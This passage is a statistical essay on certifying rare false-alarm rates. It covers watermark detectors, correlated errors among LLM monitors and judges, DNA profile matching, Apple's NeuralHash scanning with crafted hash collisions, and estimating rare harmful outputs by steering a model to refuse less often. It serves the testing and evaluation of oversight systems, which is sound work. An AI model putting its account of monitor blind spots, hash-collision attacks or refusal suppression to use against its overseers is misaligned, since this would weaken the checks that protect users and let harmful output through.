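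But the same token after the same preceding tokens always has the same colour. Suppose 60 of the 200 tokens are repeats of one sequence, such as line breaks in a list. If the repeated token is green, it adds 60 to the green count. The other 140 tokens add about 70, bringing the total to around 130, so the detector will often raise an alarm. Overall, such a text has about a 30% chance of a false alarm, roughly 10,000 times the theoretical rate. The 2023 paper noted the problem and suggested not counting repeats.

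*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) tested watermark detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys, giving a million results per setting. False alarms were far more common than the theory predicted. Earlier tests had used only about 500 texts, too few to reveal the problem. In one article about an insect, a long run of line breaks led the detector to calculate a probability of 1 in 10²¹ that so many green tokens (those the watermark favors) would appear by chance.

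Fernandez and colleagues made two corrections. They replaced the normal approximation with an exact calculation, and they counted each combination of token and preceding tokens only once per text. The measured false alarm rates then matched the theory almost perfectly, except in a variant that ignores the preceding tokens. The researchers say the false alarm rate stays controlled even below one in a million, but the support for that claim is mainly mathematical. Even a million independent results without a false alarm would only show that the rate is below 3 in a million, and these million results are not independent because they reuse the same 100,000 texts.

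Later work supports the correction but shows that it is sometimes not enough. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that the best detector for one popular type of watermark discards all repeats. For another type, discarding repeats does no harm, but the detector must also allow for different tokens that share the same random number. Better writing would not solve the problem, since people repeat themselves on purpose. One of the paper's examples is Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, which keeps returning to the claim that Brutus is an honourable man.

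Repeats across texts also matter when developers pool evidence from many texts to test whether someone trained a model on their watermarked output. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), such a test skipped repeated sequences but still produced a strong false alarm until the researchers added further deduplication rules. For the same reason, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) remove duplicates within and across texts in *TextSeal*. On a million Wikipedia passages, their ordinary detector's false alarm rate closely followed the theoretical rate down to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of 30, even a million independent passages are enough to measure rates only down to about 3 in 100,000.

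*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) applies a watermark to the bytes of a text and counts each combination of a byte and its preceding bytes only once. This gives an exact formula for the false alarm rate, so a developer can set the threshold without test data. But the formula gives the chance of a false alarm for one fixed text, averaged over all possible keys, whereas a company typically uses the same key for many texts. If a common phrase happens to score high under that key, it raises the scores of the many unwatermarked texts that contain it.

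Dependence can also make false alarms rarer. In *TANGO* (2026), natural text exceeded the threshold less often than the theory predicted. It scored lower on average than random tokens, partly because nearby tokens are correlated. For one of the models, none of 500 natural texts raised an alarm, but that result still allows a false alarm rate of up to 0.74%, more than 200 times the theoretical rate at the same threshold.

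### Building a test around users

A developer who wants to certify a monitor first has to decide how to group the test cases. Grouping by user is often a good choice, but thousands of users may reach the model through one company's app and send the same template. In that case, grouping by company is better. Fogliato and colleagues mention a similar problem with mugshots, where photos of different people taken on the same day may share a camera, lighting and background.

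The next step is to remove exact and near copies, so that n counts distinct cases. The developer should still record how often each case occurs in real traffic. If a single template makes up 1% of conversations and the monitor wrongly flags it, the false alarm rate is at least 10,000 in a million, even if the template is just one of 3 million distinct test cases. Running the monitor on the few thousand most common templates and checking each result separately takes little effort.

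A company with enough users can then draw one conversation at random from each. If the users are independent, 3 million clean conversations from 3 million users support a bound of one in a million without any assumption about r. This sample gives light and heavy users equal weight, so if heavy users trigger more false alarms per conversation, the expected false alarm rate will be higher in traffic than in the sample. Weighting each user by their number of conversations corrects for this but reduces the effective sample size again.

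A smaller developer can keep all the conversations and resample whole users. A program draws 30,000 users at random from the 30,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and includes all 100 of a user's conversations each time it draws that user. It calculates the false alarm rate and repeats this at least 1,000 times, the minimum in the ISO/IEC standard for 95% limits. The upper bound is the rate that 95% of the resamples do not exceed.

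Suppose the test produced 20 false alarms, all on one user. The bound depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Upper bound, per million |
|---|---|
| Treat all 3 million conversations as independent | 9.7 |
| Resample whole users | 20 |
| Bound the number of such users, assuming 20 false alarms each | 32 |

Resampling doubles the bound, but the bound is still too low because about 37% of the resamples leave out the affected user. The last method takes the exact bound for one event, 4.7 in 30,000 users, and multiplies it by 20 alarms per user. If the test produces no false alarms, resampling is useless because no resample contains any either, so the bound is zero. The developer then has to assume a value for r or base the bound on the number of users.

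Whichever method the developer picks, the report should give the number of cases, the number of users, how many users had a false alarm, and how many false alarms each of those users had. A reader who knows only that a monitor raised 20 false alarms in 3 million conversations can't tell whether the bound on the false alarm rate should be 9.7 or 32 in a million.

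## Multiplying the error rates of several checks

Testing 3 million innocent cases, each from a different user, is a lot of work, and combining two monitors might reduce it. Suppose monitors A and B each wrongly flag one innocent case in 1,000, a rate that a developer can check with several thousand cases. If the developer acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, the joint false alarm rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

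That multiplication is valid only if the monitors err independently. The rule that always holds is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the share of A's false alarms on which B also raises an alarm. If B goes off on 20% of them, the joint rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. This is 200 times the rate from simple multiplication.

A single common cause can produce that 20%. Suppose 0.5% of innocent conversations are about poisons, most of them with crime novelists and students. Each monitor wrongly flags a random fifth of these conversations and no other innocent ones, so each has a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Both flag the same conversation in 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% of the poison conversations, which is 0.02% of all innocent ones, or one in 5,000. This can happen even if the monitors come from different companies and share no code, as long as both tend to make errors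 on the same topic.

If a developer knows only that monitors A and B each have a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the rate at which both flag the same innocent case could be anything from zero to one in 1,000. To show that this joint rate is at most one in a million without assuming independence, the developer has to run B on A's false alarms. B would have to flag none of about 3,000 of them, and collecting that many takes about 3 million innocent cases. Combining monitors therefore saves computing time, since B runs only on what A flags, but the developer needs as much innocent traffic as it would to certify a single monitor at one in a million.

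Requiring two alarms also reduces detections. If each monitor catches 80% of harmful cases, a rule that requires both alarms catches 64% of them when the monitors' misses are independent, and between 60% and 80% otherwise.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers tested this idea in the 1980s. An aircraft or a reactor can run several programs that separate teams wrote for the same task and let them vote, in the hope that the teams made different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs each and compared the answers with those of another program that they presumed correct. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, according to Butler and Finelli. Programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at 99% confidence.

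Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting still helped, with groups of three programs deciding by majority being on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. That is roughly 70 failures per million inputs, compared with at most 1.5 if the programs had failed independently. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group. In another experiment in their review, adding a second program prevented about 70% of the first one's failures, so P(B | A), the probability that the second program fails when the first does, was about 30%.

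Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why programs fail together even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Write θ(x) for the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

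where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is what simple multiplication gives, and the variance comes on top. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the formula gives 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

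The poison example works the same way, and it suggests how to choose better pairs of monitors. In a later model by Littlewood and Miller, the teams can use different methods, and how hard an input is depends on the method. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the joint rate can be lower than multiplication gives. A monitor that reads conversations might pair well with a check for automated account activity, because a crime novelist's activity would rarely look automated, but someone would have to measure this. Airbus used separately written programs on its A320 family, and Littlewood and colleagues note that the aircraft's certification did not rely on them.

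### Independence that nobody can test

Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently when their failure rates are low enough. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If the real figure were once in 10 million hours, a tester who watched for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and might conclude that the programs were independent.

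When two monitors each have a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, testing can easily show that multiplying their rates gives too low a figure. If the true joint rate is one in 5,000, a million innocent cases will contain about 200 joint false alarms. But suppose a developer combines two monitors that each err once in 100,000 cases and advertises a joint rate of one in 10 billion. If the true joint rate is one in 10 million, a test on 3 million innocent cases has a 74% chance of showing no joint false alarms. That result would support a bound of one in a million, and any lower figure would depend on assuming that the monitors err independently.

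Modeling how errors coincide doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can show such a model is wrong where joint errors are common enough to count, but can't show that it holds at much lower rates.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many AI monitors are language models trained on similar text with similar methods, which is a reason to expect them to make the same errors. Since 2025, several research groups have measured these shared errors.

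*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

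A monitor can be wrong about an innocent case only by flagging it, so the relevant measure is how often models are wrong at the same time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. For each of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

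Kohli tried to explain the shared errors by difficulty, grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. This accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. Eckhardt and Lee meant difficulty for the population of programs, and a pair that people find easy can still be hard for every current language model, so this result doesn't refute them.

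The errors of more recent models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. Across six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as between three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). Only pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a low correlation (0.07).

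For two monitors with the same false alarm rate p and a correlation r between their false alarms, the joint rate is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

The table applies this to two monitors, each with an error rate of one in 1,000. It is only an illustration, because the judges in these studies erred on roughly 8% to 37% of cases, and the correlation may differ at a strict threshold.

| Source of the correlation | r | Joint false alarms per million |
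|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 |
| One leading and one small model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 71 |
| Ten judges built from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 211 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 391 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 560 |

To keep the joint rate at 2 in a million, the correlation r would have to be about 0.001. These studies used around 1,000 test items, which is too few to distinguish a correlation that small from zero or from 0.02.

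Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much. Using the design effect formula, Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and Kohli estimates that the nine models were worth 2.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

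A developer who wants a second monitor should therefore look for one that makes mistakes on different cases from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the number of independent judges they were worth from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. Rewording the prompt, which is the easiest way to make a "second" monitor, did not reduce shared errors on the same test.

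### Matching DNA profiles in Arizona

Forensic DNA analysis multiplies many more numbers together. The standard American profile in the 2000s recorded a person's variants at 13 places in the genome, called loci. Analysts estimate how common the variants are at each locus and multiply the frequencies. This method, called the product rule, assumes that the variants at one locus carry no information about those at another. If one person in 13 shared a suspect's variants at each of nine loci, the rule would estimate that about one person in 11 billion shared them at all nine.

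In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, noticed two felons whose DNA profiles matched at nine of the 13 loci. The FBI put the odds of this for unrelated people at 1 in 113 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of 'matches'* (2008), yet the men appeared to be unrelated, since one was black and the other white. A defence lawyer later obtained a court order for a search of the whole database. Mueller (2008) reports in *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies* that among 65,493 profiles, 122 pairs matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve.

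These numbers look like a refutation of the FBI's odds until one counts the comparisons. The database contains

65,493 × 65,492 / 2 = 2,144,633,778 pairs,

and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci out of 13. The search therefore gave about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a nine-locus match. With the rounded figure of 1 in 13 for each locus, the chance that a pair matches at nine given loci and differs at the other four is

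(1/13)⁹ × (12/13)⁴,

or about 1 in 14.6 billion. Multiplying by 1.5 trillion gives about 105 expected matches. Mueller's simulations, which used real frequencies for five ethnic groups, gave 100.

The FBI's 1 in 113 billion is the probability that an unrelated person matches one particular profile at nine particular loci. The Arizona search accepted a match between any two people at any nine loci, so it had many more chances to find one. The same effect makes it more likely than not that two people in a room of 23 share a birthday. An AI company would face this problem if it compared every account with every other to find attackers who had registered twice.

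### Relatives and the remaining disagreement

The product rule does much worse on the ten-locus matches. Mueller calculated that it predicts 3.9 of them, and the search found 20.

Relatives are one common cause, since full siblings inherit their variants from the same two parents and so are far more likely than strangers to match at many loci. Another is population structure, the tendency of people to have children within smaller groups in which some variants are more common. Mueller simulated databases with different amounts of each. Structure alone, at the top of the range that forensic analysts usually assume, gave 154 nine-locus matches but only 6 ten-locus ones. Siblings alone also produced too many nine-locus matches before they produced enough ten-locus ones. Parent-child pairs had little effect.

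Combining the two worked better, but only if the database contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of siblings. Even under the best combinations, a result like Arizona's had a probability of only 9% to 12%. Mueller concluded that either the database contained that many siblings or the theory needed changing, and suggested checking a few hundred people in it for siblings.

Others see the case as a success for the theory. *Matching and Partial Matching*, a set of University of Washington course slides, quotes the statistician James Curran's view that the theory predicts such matches and that they strengthen the models. The slides also describe Bruce Weir's test on 14,768 Australian profiles, in which the product rule predicted the number of five-locus matches well on average. But the disagreement is about matches at ten loci, and that database had too few matches at six or more for a serious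 test. Mueller points out that most tests of independence compare only two loci at a time, and cites theoretical work in which departures from the product rule grow with the number of loci. Similarly, a developer who tests three monitors only in pairs could miss a dependence among all three.

The clearest check of the product rule comes from New Zealand. Kaye and Sensabaugh's *Reference Guide on DNA Identification Evidence* describes a comparison of all 10,907 profiles in the country's national DNA database, which used six loci. The rule gave each pair of unrelated people about a 1 in 50 million chance of matching, so the 59 million pairs should have contained about one match, but they contained ten. Eight were between twins or brothers, and one came from a man who had given a second sample under another name. Only one seemed to involve unrelated people. The product rule was accurate for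 unrelated people, but the actual rate of matches was about ten times higher because some pairs were relatives or the same person.

The FBI opposed more searches in the United States, which could have narrowed the dispute, but courts in Illinois and Maryland ordered them. The Illinois search found 903 pairs matching at nine or more loci among about 220,000 profiles. Scaling up Arizona's 144 matches by the number of possible pairs would have given about 1,600, so Arizona may have been unusual. In Maryland, three pairs matched at all 13 loci. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that these were most likely duplicates, twins or brothers, but officials never checked.

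### Laboratory errors

A DNA match can also be wrong because someone swapped two samples or contaminated one. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, included this in the calculation. Write m for the chance that an unrelated person's profile really matches, and e for the chance that the laboratory reports a match when there is none. If the suspect is not the source, the probability of a reported match is

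m + e × (1 − m).

With m at one in a billion and e at one in 10,000, the total is almost one in 10,000. Testing more loci might reduce m to one in a trillion, but the total would barely change. The probabilities of separate causes of error add up, so the most common cause largely determines the total. In this example, an expert who quotes only m to a jury overstates the evidence by a factor of 100,000. The match involving the New Zealand man with two names is a small example of this, because no calculation about genes would have predicted it.

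Suppose monitors A and B are independent and have a joint false alarm rate of one in a million, but a logging bug attaches someone else's alarm to one innocent conversation in 100,000. The total false alarm rate is then about 11 in a million. A third monitor could nearly eliminate the one in a million that comes from A and B, but it would not reduce the ten in a million that come from the bug if the bug is in the step that records the system's final decision. Anyone certifying such a system has to test all of it, including the database that links conversations to accounts and the people who act on its alarms.

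### Apple's one in a trillion

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people upload to iCloud. Its software, NeuralHash, turns an image into a 96-bit code and is supposed to give the same code to resized or cropped copies. The system would compare each photo's code with those of known abuse images. Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion.

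Apple (2021) explained the figure in a review of the system's security. The company compared 100 million innocent photos with the database of known images and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million per photo, and required 30 matches in an account before its servers could read any of them. Apple set this threshold for a photo library larger than any that existed.

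The calculation is the binomial one. If an account holds n photos and each matches falsely with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least 30 false matches is

1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 29, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Apple didn't state n, the number of photos in a library, in the review, but it can be calculated. With p at one in a million, the result stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos. For a library of 10,000 photos, it is about 1 in 10⁹², which is so small that an error is bound to be more likely to come from some other cause.

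Apple's assumed rate of one false match per million photos looks cautious for photos in general but optimistic for pornography. Three false matches in 100 million photos give an upper bound of about 0.08 in a million, so the assumed rate was about 13 times the bound. (Apple called its margin two orders of magnitude, but one in a million is only 33 times the measured rate.) Innocent pornography seems more likely than holiday photos to be confused with abuse images, and Apple tested only about 500,000 pornographic images. It found no false matches among them, which supports an upper bound of 6 in a million, six times the rate Apple presented as the worst case.

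Independence is the weaker assumption. People often take many nearly identical shots of the same thing, and NeuralHash is designed to give similar pictures the same code. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a series of 30 such photos that all get the same code. If that code matches the database by chance, all 30 photos match. If the chance of such a match is one in a million per series, about one account in a billion would wrongly exceed the threshold, a thousand times the promised rate. Counting all photos with the same code as one match would prevent this. An AI company that suspends an account after 30 alarms has the same problem if one user can trigger all 30 by working on one unusual project.

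### The critics and the second check

Lewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions*, made two objections to Apple's test. The first was that 100 million photos is a small sample, since WhatsApp users alone uploaded 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. This is less convincing than the second objection, because 100 million photos are plenty for a bound of one in a million if they resemble the photos people upload. The second was that Apple hadn't described the photos, and that NeuralHash might behave differently on different kinds of image.

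Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* called the threshold calculation fairly reasonable as long as nobody tries to cause false matches. The calculation fails if an attacker makes harmless-looking images with the same codes as known abuse images and sends them to a victim. All 30 matches then have the same cause, so they aren't independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

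Apple had planned for this. Before any person looked at the matches, its servers would compare them with the database again, using a second, independent hash. Educated Guesswork replied that the second hash would also have to be secret, because an attacker who knew both could make an image that fooled both. Finally, Apple's reviewers would look at a version of each matching image, such as a low-resolution copy, and report the account only if they saw child abuse. If NeuralHash wrongly matched a picture of a dog, the second hash might match it too, but a reviewer would reject it. Reviewers find different images difficult than a hash does, so this check probably adds more protection than another hash would. Apple didn't include human review in its one-in-a-trillion figure.

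### Faces that share a code

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but NeuralHash stayed on its devices. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel confirmed the suspicion that NeuralHash's false match rate depends on the kind of image. They ran it on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and the same number of photos without people. The photos without people produced no false matches, but among the faces there were 12 cases in which clearly different photos had the same code.

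The cause was dependence between the bits. In photos without people, each bit was 1 about half the time and was nearly independent of the others. In faces, 30 of the 96 bits were noticeably lopsided, and many pairs of bits tended to match or to differ. Allowing only for the lopsidedness, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that the first false match would come after about 12 trillion faces, but it came after about 70,000. For faces, the 96 bits were equivalent to only about 31 independent ones.

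They estimate that with 100 million face photos, about 5% would share a code with a different photo. Like the Arizona search, this involves comparing every photo with every other one, whereas Apple would have compared each photo only with the database. The 12 false matches occurred among about 20.5 billion pairs, or one in 1.7 billion. If the database held 200,000 images that resembled a user's portraits as closely as the celebrity photos resemble each other, about one portrait in 8,500 would match, which is more than 100 times Apple's worst-case rate. At a rounded rate of one in 10,000, a user with 100,000 such portraits would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of reaching 30 false matches, even if the matches were independent.

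This is probably too pessimistic about Apple's system. Celebrity portraits are mostly frontal and similarly framed, so they resemble each other more than family photos resemble images of abuse. Apple's test also used the real database. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to abuse images and acknowledge that error rates on them may be somewhat lower. They also accept that the 30-match threshold and human review can substantially reduce false accusations. Still, Apple reproduced all their results, and the error rate varies too much between kinds of image for one assumed figure to apply to everybody.

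The study also makes the near-duplicate problem look slightly less serious. Only about a third of the near-identical face photos had exactly the same code, so a user might need a series of about 90 shots to produce 30 matches. Because small differences often change the code, NeuralHash would also miss many altered copies of known abuse images.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the same test on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that over 150 organisations use to find abuse images. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, one of the program's creators, which doesn't explain how he arrived at it. PhotoDNA counts two images as a match if the distance between their codes is below a threshold, which Microsoft keeps secret. At a threshold of 150, the celebrity photos produced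 one false match, and at 175 they produced 32.

Whether this contradicts the claim depends on what the 50 billion refers to. If it refers to comparisons between two images, a program that met the claim would have had a 34% chance of at least one false match among 20.5 billion pairs. The result at 150 is then unremarkable, but the 32 false matches at 175 are far too many to fit the claim. However, Microsoft, Farid and an American child protection centre set the requirement in 2008 for each image checked, and PhotoDNA compares each image with a whole database. With a million entries in the database, the program could make only one false match in 50 million billion comparisons to meet that requirement.

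## Estimating error rates rarer than the data can show

One way to estimate an error rate that no test has measured is to multiply the error rates of several checks. Another is to extrapolate from a monitor's scores. A monitor that raises no alarm on 300,000 innocent conversations still scores each one, and the highest scores show how close it came to a false alarm.

### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

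Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very high values. Statisticians proved in the 1970s that for a wide range of distributions, the part above a high enough level has nearly the same form, which they call the generalized Pareto distribution. To use it, a developer picks a level u below the alarm threshold t and finds the share q of innocent cases that score above u. The false alarm rate is then approximately

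q × (1 + ξ × (t − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how far the scores spread out above the level, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly they thin out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes q × e^(−(t − u)/σ), so raising the threshold by σ divides the rate by about 2.7. When ξ is positive, the scores thin out more slowly. When ξ is negative, no score can be more than σ/|ξ| above the level.

Suppose one innocent case in 1,000 scores above the level, the scale is 1 and the threshold is 6.9 above the level.

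| Shape ξ | False alarms per million |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 (no score is more than 5 above the level) |
| −0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 13 |

Analysts usually estimate the shape and scale by picking the values that make the observed tail scores most probable. With k scores above the level, the standard error of the shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. For 300 scores this is 0.06 if the true shape is 0 and 0.07 if it is 0.2, so a few hundred scores are usually enough to distinguish those two shapes. They aren't enough to reliably distinguish 0 from 0.1, even though that difference changes the false alarm rate fivefold. With only 100 scores, even 0 and 0.2 are hard to distinguish.

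Suppose a curve with a shape of 0 and a scale of 1 perfectly fits 300 tail scores from 300,000 cases. The best estimate of the false alarm rate is one in a million, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 4 in a million. If none of the 300,000 cases reached the threshold, counting alone would give an upper bound of 10 in a million. The curve lowers the bound by a bit more than half, if it still holds where there are no data. Reducing the standard error of the shape to 0.01 would take 10,000 tail scores, which would require 10 million innocent cases. That many cases would produce about ten false alarms, so the developer could estimate the rate by counting them instead.

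The result also depends on choices that the data don't determine. A lower level gives more scores to fit, but the formula is an approximation that improves as the level rises. Converting scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds doesn't change the monitor's alarms, but it changes the shape of the tail and can change the extrapolated rate. If a monitor gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the tail has too few distinct values to fit well.

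### A small group in the far tail

The more serious problem is that the highest scores may come from a different group of people than the scores just below them. Suppose one in 200,000 innocent conversations comes from a virologist, and a monitor for biological weapons scores all of these far above its threshold, which adds 5 false alarms per million conversations. A sample of 300,000 conversations has a 22% chance of including none from virologists. The tail scores then look the same as they would if no virologists used the system, and the fitted curve gives an upper bound of 4 in a million, although the true rate is about 6 in a million.

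Extrapolating further makes the error much larger. At a threshold 13.8 above the level, the same curve predicts one false alarm in a billion. If the virologists' conversations score above that threshold too, the true rate is about 5,000 times the prediction. No statistical test of the 300 tail scores could detect this error, because the sample contains no conversations from the virologists.

Counting is safer here because if any group, even one nobody has thought of, added more than 10 false alarms per million conversations, a random sample of 300,000 would contain a false alarm from that group at least 95% of the time. This is also why the counting bound can't go lower without more data.

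A developer who knows about the virologists can sample their conversations separately. If the monitor raises no alarm on 3,000 of them, the upper bound on the virologists' false alarm rate is 0.1%. Since they write one conversation in 200,000, they add at most 5 false alarms per billion conversations to the overall rate. But this only works if the developer knows that a group exists and what share of traffic it makes up.

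### Forecasting from a thousand queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict from a small test whether a model would do something harmful once many more people used it. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour, then converted p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.

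They then took the ten highest test scores and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high as each one. A straight line corresponds to a shape of 0. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points run from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of queries. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast of the highest score among 100,000 queries.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with results on much larger ones. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast was off.

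| Forecast | Test queries | Top ten scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 100 to 1,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a set value | 100 to 1,000 | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of any harmful output in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. If the typical error of a factor of 50 is for these same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten when 900 test queries were used to forecast for 90,000.

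The middle row is closest to a false alarm rate, because both are the share of cases that score above a set value. An error of a factor of six or seven is small for such a long extrapolation, and the baseline's errors show why one should fit the tail separately from the bulk of the scores. A developer could use such a forecast to pick a threshold worth testing, but not to support a certificate, because Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range for each forecast and list adding one as future work.

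The experiments were also easier than real use because the test queries and the later ones came from the same generator. Any kind of query that appeared later could also have appeared in the test, which was not true of the virologists' queries. Jones and colleagues say they did not study differences between test queries and later ones. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

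### Importance sampling and splitting

Other methods produce rare events on purpose and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, a researcher draws cases from a distorted source in which the event is common. As an example, take the chance of getting 20 heads in a row with a fair coin, which is 1 in 1,048,576:

1. Toss a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. About 12% of runs of 20 tosses are all heads.
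2. Give each all-heads run a weight, which is its probability with the fair coin divided by its probability with the biased one. This is (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 in a million.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs. The result is close to 0.12 × 7.8, or about 0.95 in a million, which is the right answer.

With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 9%. Getting the same precision with a fair coin would take about 145 million runs. The method needs exact probabilities under both sources, and the distorted source must be able to produce every version of the event. If the distorted source rarely or never produces some versions, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error may not be visible in the results.

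Splitting uses the fair coin throughout. It starts with 1,000 runs of five tosses, of which about 31 will be all heads. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again, and adds five more tosses to each. After four stages, the estimated probability of 20 heads in a row is the product of the shares that survived each stage. Each share is about 1/32, so the estimate is close to (1/32)⁴, or 1 in 1,048,576. Multiplying the shares doesn't assume the stages are independent, because each share counts only runs that survived the earlier stages. For more complicated events, it is hard to tell which unfinished runs are promising.

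### Rare outputs of language models

Several groups applied these methods to language models in 2026. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

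For importance sampling, they made the distorted source by changing the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. To keep the two sources similar, they could blend this altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. Across their experiments, the estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

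That comparison only covers events common enough to appear in 10,000 direct samples. Some of the estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Direct sampling can't check that estimate, since 10,000 harmless answers only support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. A paraphrase of the same request had an estimated rate of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher, so a very low rate for one wording is weak evidence about the rates for similar ones.

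Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst result on unseen requests. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, using 30% to make the predictions and 70% to check them. The predictions were accurate, but the set used for checking was only 2.3 times as large as the other, and most requests probably had paraphrases in both.

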